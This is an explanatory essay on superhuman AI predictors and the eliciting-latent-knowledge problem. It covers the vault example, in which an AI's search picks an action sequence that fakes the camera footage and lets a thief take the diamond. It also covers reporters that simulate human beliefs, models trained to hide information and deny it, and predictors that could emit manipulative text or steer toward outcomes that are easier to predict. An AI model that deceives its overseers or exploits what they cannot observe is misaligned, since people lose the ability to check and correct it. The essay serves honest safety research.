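More time wouldn't help people who had given the machine the wrong goal and didn't realise it. Wiener thought learning machines might one day decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train them on a series of real nuclear wars, so they would have to learn from war games with artificial scoring rules. If the rules gave a point for each enemy base destroyed and took nothing off for lost cities, a machine could correctly predict the result of every move and win on points while its own country was wiped out.

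In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview with U.S. News & World Report, Wiener said the danger of machines getting the upper hand was "essentially intellectual laziness". He meant that people leave decisions to machines because they worship gadgets or don't want to decide for themselves. He guessed that people used computers intelligently in only 10 percent of cases. His warning about careless users is fair, but a machine's answers can also mislead careful users if they depend on something those users can't observe.

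### The guarded vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with a diamond in a vault. An AI controls the vault's many security devices, and the owners can see the room only through a camera. The AI has two main parts. A predictor takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure runs many sequences through the predictor, estimates how people would rate the predicted footage for each, and carries out the sequence with the highest estimated rating.

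Some sequences of actions are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. One of these might let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. Suppose one sequence in 1,000 does this and produces footage that looks better than any other. If the search tries ten sequences at random, it has about a 1 percent chance of finding such a trick. If it tries 5,000, the chance is over 99 percent, and it then picks the trick because the footage looks best. This failure doesn't require any intent to deceive, and a more thorough search makes it more likely.

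To predict the footage correctly, the predictor has to take the fake picture into account, so its internal calculations presumably represent the theft even though its output doesn't show it. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge, and the problem of training a system to report it is known as eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK.

An obvious approach is to add a "reporter", a part of the network that reads the predictor's internal values and answers questions about the vault. People can train it on simple cases where they know the right answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" puts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the footage. The table shows how each would answer when asked whether the diamond is still there.

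| Case | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet night | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft in full view of the camera | no | no | no |
| Theft hidden by a fake picture | no | no | yes |

People can provide reliable answers only for the first two cases, where the reporters agree. If people also make mistakes, training favours the wrong reporter. For example, if they mislabel 100 of 10,000 training cases, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 100, while a perfect human simulator makes the same mistakes and is marked right on all 10,000. Training a chatbot on people's approval carries the same risk, because it can reward the model for saying what its judges would believe instead of what is true.

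The owners could install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible, but they don't want to rely on it, because a sufficiently capable search might find a way to fool them all. Relying on cameras would also leave the owners in a contest with their own security system.

A more basic problem is that the predictor may not contain the knowledge we want to elicit. The network that Vafa and colleagues trained on orbits predicted positions almost perfectly without representing Newton's law. A predictor might likewise use a shortcut to predict the footage correctly without representing the fact that the diamond is gone. This seems less likely if it predicts correctly across many unfamiliar kinds of tampering, but accuracy alone doesn't prove that a translator could find that fact in the predictor.

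### Attempts to get the truth out

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about a system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. In their example, a model reads reports of temperature, rainfall and wind, and its developers ask whether the sun was shining. The developers have no record of sunshine, so they can't reward the right answer. The model may learn to give its own best estimate or the answer an evaluator would accept.

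The theorem rules out certainty, but it doesn't show that honest systems are unlikely. It also doesn't rule out methods that examine a network's internal values. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* tested such a method on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Simple formulas applied to the models' internal values usually recovered the right answer even when the output was wrong.

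Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information but deny having it. One model, for example, wrote replies that fitted a female user but denied having information about the user's sex. The most effective way to expose the hidden information was to write the start of a model's reply and let the model continue it. In both projects, researchers had planted the false answers themselves, so they knew there was something to find and could check whether they had found it. People would not have that advantage if the machine had information that nobody else had.

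In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) tried to do without any human answers. Their method searches for a set of true-or-false labels that fit together. A set scores high if the model can easily predict each label from the others, and loses points for contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as true. The search starts with a few random labels, then adds and revises labels one at a time, usually keeping a change only if it raises the score.

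On questions about arithmetic and common misconceptions, models trained on these labels did as well as models trained on the correct ones. In another test, the model had to pick which of two blog posts a man had written. The method reached 80 percent accuracy, matching training on the correct answers, while human annotators reached about 60 percent. This is encouraging because the method brought out the model's knowledge even on a task where the model did better than people.

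But coherent labels aren't necessarily true. Wen and colleagues also tested whether the method could find a preference they had invented, for poems that mention the sun. It did no better than chance, because the model didn't already associate good poetry with the sun. In other cases, a model may have several coherent ideas that the labels could follow. One is "what most people believe", and labels based on it could fit together very well even where most people are wrong.

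Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found this kind of confusion in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. When they gave various methods political statements to sort by factual accuracy, most sorted them by political leaning instead. The researchers also tried training sets with few or no examples of what the methods had to detect, such as malicious computer commands, and mixed sums with political opinions that have no correct answer. No method did reliably well on any of these problems, and combining methods helped only partly. The experiments used fairly small models from 2024, so newer ones may do better, but people would need more reliable methods before trusting a machine on questions they can't answer themselves.

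*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model with evaluators of varying quality, telling it each time how good the evaluator is. Users would then ask it to respond as if an ideal evaluator were judging the answer. This could work if the model learns that better evaluators come closer to the truth, but it never trains with an ideal evaluator, so how it will generalise remains uncertain.

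In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped that by the end of 2022 they would either be well on the way to solving the problem or understand much better why it is difficult. A researcher at the Alignment Research Center, which published their report, says its progress in 2025 was the fastest since 2022. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's executive director writes that it now aims to explain how networks produce their behaviour and to use those explanations to detect when a system is pursuing the wrong aims, which the director calls an ambitious bet.

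### Checks that don't need a better forecaster

People can check some things about a forecaster without having the information it uses. The simplest check, which takes no skill at forecasting, is to record its forecasts, wait for the outcomes and calculate a Brier score.

Scoring predictions against outcomes works well for frequent events that resolve soon, but poorly for rare disasters. Suppose a machine puts the chance of an accident at 0.1 percent in each case, when the true chance is 1 percent. After 100 cases, there is still a 37 percent chance that no accident has happened, and if none has, the machine will look excellent. It takes about 300 cases to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one accident. Scoring also depends on an accurate record of what happened. In the vault example, a machine that predicted the faked footage would get a perfect score even though the diamond was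 gone.

A second check can be made before the outcome is known. Suppose a forecaster gives the three candidates in an election chances of 50, 40 and 25 percent. Exactly one of them will win, so the chances should add up to 100 percent, but they add up to 115. At least one must be too high, and anyone can see this without knowing anything about the candidates. A forecaster who bet at these odds would pay 50, 40 and 25 cents for tickets that each pay $1 if their candidate wins, and would lose 15 cents whoever won.

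The simplest repair is to take 5 points off each forecast, which leaves 45, 35 and 20 percent. Whoever wins, this lowers the total squared error by 3 × 0.05², or 0.0075, which is small compared with the remaining error of at least 0.465. The repair can also make an individual forecast worse. If the first candidate wins, the squared error on her forecast rises from 0.25 to about 0.30.

Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr proposed checks of this kind in 2023 to find mistakes in machines that are better than people. They found that a chess engine that played far better than any human gave conflicting evaluations of equivalent positions, and that GPT-4 predicted sports records that got worse over time, which is impossible. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it, as with the three tickets. Forecasters that were more consistent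 by this measure also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known.

The link between consistency and accuracy is far from perfect. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to reconcile related forecasts using the reasoning behind them, and compared it with other methods. They tested whether the chances of all possible outcomes added up to 100 percent, and whether a narrower event ever got a higher chance than a broader one that includes it. The table shows the change from the original forecasts, where a negative number is an improvement.

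| Method | Brier score | Errors in totals | Narrower event rated likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues' trained model | −9.3% | −86% | −83% |
| Combining ten runs of the forecaster | −6.6% | −42% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% | −100% |
| Language model without the special training | +4.0% | −100% | −100% |

The last method removed every inconsistency but made the forecasts less accurate. An inconsistency proves that something is wrong, but consistent answers can still all be wrong. A forecaster who gives the three candidates 10, 10 and 80 percent passes the test even if the third has just withdrawn. A human simulator could also pass, since a false belief that the diamond is safe can be coherent. Consistency checks are good for catching careless errors, but weak against a machine whose errors are consistent with each other.

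### Is a pure predictor dangerous?

A predictor with no goals of its own only answers questions, and some researchers see this as a reason to build predictors instead of machines that act. Wiener made a similar suggestion in his 1964 interview. People were asking for machines to tell them when to push the nuclear button, but he thought they needed machines to tell them what would happen if they pushed it, and when not to push it.

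In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues make a detailed case for predictors. They imagine a model that makes each prediction as accurate as it can, without choosing one answer to make the next easier. Such a model wouldn't take over computers to improve its forecasts. People could use it without solving ELK by asking it to predict useful human work, such as what a team of safety researchers would write after a year on a problem. Hubinger and colleagues also think prediction is a simple goal and therefore relatively easy to train into a network. They call this approach the safest known way to get human-level or slightly superhuman work out of language models.

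Most of the rest of their paper is about how this could go wrong. One danger is that the model might predict what another AI would write. Suppose people ask for a research result so difficult that humans have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing it in the time allowed. The model also assigns a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligent AI exists and would certainly publish something that looks like the result. If such a text appears, the AI is about ten times as likely as humans to have written it. The model's best prediction is then a text designed to manipulate the reader, even though the model itself has no hostile aims.

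If people ask for something humans have a 1 in 10 chance of producing, the chance of a hostile author falls to about 1 percent. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest asking for less, or describing a world in which powerful AI is unlikely. They accept that this limits the method, because no wording, however careful, can safely get the model to produce work beyond any conceivable group of people. The argument also assumes that the model reasons about who might have written a text. They had some evidence of this from GPT-3.5, which ended an article about AI by attributing it to an AI writer, though they note that the model's later training may have caused the attribution.

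A predictor's forecasts could also change what happens. Suppose a bank has a 2 percent chance of failing if the published forecast is 2 percent, but a 98 percent chance if the published forecast is 98 percent, because customers panic. Either forecast would be correct once published, and both have the same expected error (a Brier score of about 0.02). Accuracy alone would therefore give a predictor no reason to choose the forecast that makes failure unlikely. Hubinger and colleagues worry that a model might steer towards whatever future is easiest to predict, which could be one in which people have died, because living people are harder to predict.

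Whether a real model would do this depends on its training. Historical records contain no cases where the model's own forecasts affected the outcome, so training on them neither rewards nor punishes this kind of influence. That could change if developers retrained a widely used forecaster on events its published forecasts had helped cause. Under one proposed safeguard, people would commit to ignoring the forecast whenever a random number generator gives a certain result, then ask the model what would happen in that case. But other people's predictors might still affect the outcome, and Hubinger and colleagues were generally pessimistic about this approach.

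A predictor can also easily become part of an agent. The vault's designers only had to add a search over actions, which is far simpler to build than the predictor. Even without a built-in search, a person who asks a machine about 5,000 plans and carries out the one with the best forecast is doing the search by hand. If she can't assess the plans herself, she can pick a disastrous one for the same reason the vault's AI did. Friedl and colleagues note that their theorem also applies to systems that only answer questions, so removing a machine's goals doesn't guarantee honest answers.

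A pure predictor therefore seems safer than an agent with the same knowledge, because it leaves people a chance to refuse. How much safer depends on how often they do. It is unclear how many current systems this argument covers. In 2023, Hubinger and colleagues were unsure whether models trained on human feedback still counted as predictors, and developers have since trained models much more heavily to solve problems and carry out tasks.

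### What else a catastrophe would require

Predicting better than people can't cause a catastrophe by itself. A machine that knows how to crash a power grid does no damage until it has access to the grid or persuades someone who does. Someone must also want the damage, or the machine must be working towards a goal that allows it. It could have such a goal because people chose its score badly, because its search exploits what people can't see, or because it picked up aims in training. People must then fail to notice in time, or be unable to stop it. The damage must also be too great to repair, which is true of a nuclear war but not of most bad forecasts.

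People can act on each of these conditions separately, for example by limiting what a machine can control or by requiring a delay before it carries out a plan. Wiener said that machines won't declare war "unless we create a setup by which they will". But a growing lead in prediction could weaken several safeguards at once. The more often a machine is right, the harder it is to justify a delay or a human veto, and accurate predictions also make it easier to find a plan that gets past these safeguards.

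A machine that predicts worse than people could still cause a catastrophe. A crude alarm connected directly to nuclear missiles could start a war by mistaking a flock of birds for an attack, even if any radar operator could have told the difference.
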